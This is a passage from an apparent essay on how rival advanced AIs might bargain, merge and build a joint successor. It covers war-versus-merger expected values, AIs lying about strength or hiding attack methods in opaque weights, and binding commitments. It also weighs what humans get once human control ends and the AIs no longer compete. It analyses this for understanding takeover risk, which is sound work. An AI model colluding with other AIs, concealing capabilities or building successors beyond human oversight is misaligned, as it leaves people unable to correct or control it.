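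An opaque parent may also not know what to ask for. As Salib pointed out, an AI might be no better than its developer at reading the goals it has learned. Imagine an AI that is 70% sure it wants paperclips and could fight its rival instead of merging. It has a 50% chance of winning, and the war would destroy 20% of all resources. Fighting gives it 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources on average, and if it wins, it will act on its real goals even if they don't involve paperclips. A merger would devote half of the resources to paperclips. If that share is worthless to the AI when it is wrong about its goals, merging is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on average. The AI would therefore fight, and it would have to be more than 80% sure of its goals for merging to be better.

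The parents could instead tell the successor to work out what each of them really wanted. This would protect each parent from its own mistakes, but neither would know any longer what it was agreeing to. The successor might discover that one parent had wanted something the other would never have accepted, and by then neither parent would exist to object.

Either parent might also misstate its goals before construction begins. This is less of a problem than in ordinary bargaining, because the successor will pursue whatever goals its parents gave it. A paperclip maximizer that claims to want staples will get staples, so it has little to gain from lying about its goals. But it could still lie about how strong it is or how small a share it would accept. Verified construction can't expose these lies, because it only confirms that the successor matches the agreement. The parents could check each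 other's claims against training records, if those records survive unaltered, but an AI's goals may have changed since its training.

A lie about assets could do more damage. Each parent has to hand over its computers, money and weapons, and be confident that the other has kept back nothing important. If each has 1,000 computers and one hides 10, the successor still has 1,990, and the hidden 10 are little threat to it. A secret method of breaking into those 1,990 computers would be much more dangerous, and an opaque parent could carry it in its weights where nobody could find it. The parents could hand over their assets in stages, so that the successor grew strong before either had given up everything. That limits the damage from ordinary cheating, but it doesn't help much against a method of attack, which can't be counted like computers or money.

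### Commitments made too early

An AI may come to the negotiation with commitments that prevent any agreement. Suppose one AI has bound itself never to accept less than 60% of the resources, and another never to accept less than 50%. No split satisfies both, even if each can verify everything about the other and about the successor they could build. If they made these commitments before they understood what a merger offered, both might regret them.

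People could create such commitments for sensible reasons. A company might train its purchasing agent to refuse poor offers however long the other side holds out. A government might order a military AI never to transfer its weapons to another system. These rules protect people against ordinary threats, but they would also rule out a joint successor. If the agents later become much more capable, the rules could survive as part of what they value, with nobody left who has the authority to cancel them.

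Opacity makes this worse because others can adjust their demands to a commitment only if they can see it. If the first AI had shown its rival that it could not accept less than 60%, the rival might have settled for 40% instead of committing itself to 50%. An opaque AI can claim to be committed, but its rival has good reason to think it is bluffing. The AI therefore has all the disadvantages of being bound and gets little of the bargaining power.

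Developers could reduce the risk by writing exceptions into such rules while they still control them. An agent might refuse any offer below 60% unless both sides can verify an agreement that is better for each than fighting. The rule would still hold against opponents who can only make threats. The exception would have to be narrow, because an opponent that could fake verification would exploit it. Writing the exception in 2026 would also be far easier than negotiating it between two superintelligences that had already bound themselves.

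### What people outside the agreement would get

If the rebuilding succeeded, the AIs would have a partner they could trust because they had made it. This would help people outside the agreement much less. The successor would carry on the goals of the AIs that built it, perhaps in a form that only AIs could read, and those AIs would not need to make their goals acceptable to anyone else.

People might still benefit indirectly if one of the AIs that merged to form the successor cared about them. Suppose three AIs merge with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and human welfare makes up a tenth of the third AI's goal. Human welfare then has a weight of 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% in the successor's goal. The share of resources people get depends on how each goal's value rises with the resources spent on it. If value rises linearly, at the same rate for every goal, a successor that maximizes the weighted sum spends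 everything on the goal with the largest weight, and people get nothing. If value rises logarithmically, the successor divides resources in proportion to the weights, and people get 2%, which could be an enormous amount if the successor controls a galaxy. Even then, people would be relying on a goal that one opaque AI happened to have.

The rebuilding could also spare people a war between AIs, which might kill them whichever side won. If the parents had promised people something and wrote it into the successor's goals, the promise would probably be safer than with two rival AIs, either of which might find a reason to break it. But people who had survived by playing the AIs against each other would lose that protection once the AIs merged.

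People would have much more influence if the AIs built their successor before human control ended. People would still own the computers used to build it, and could refuse to hand over any assets until they had read the successor's goals for themselves. They could even be the trusted third party that Dai thought self-modifying AIs would need, since neither AI could complete the change without them. But to vouch for the successor's goals, people would have to be able to read the new system themselves rather than rely on the AIs to read it.
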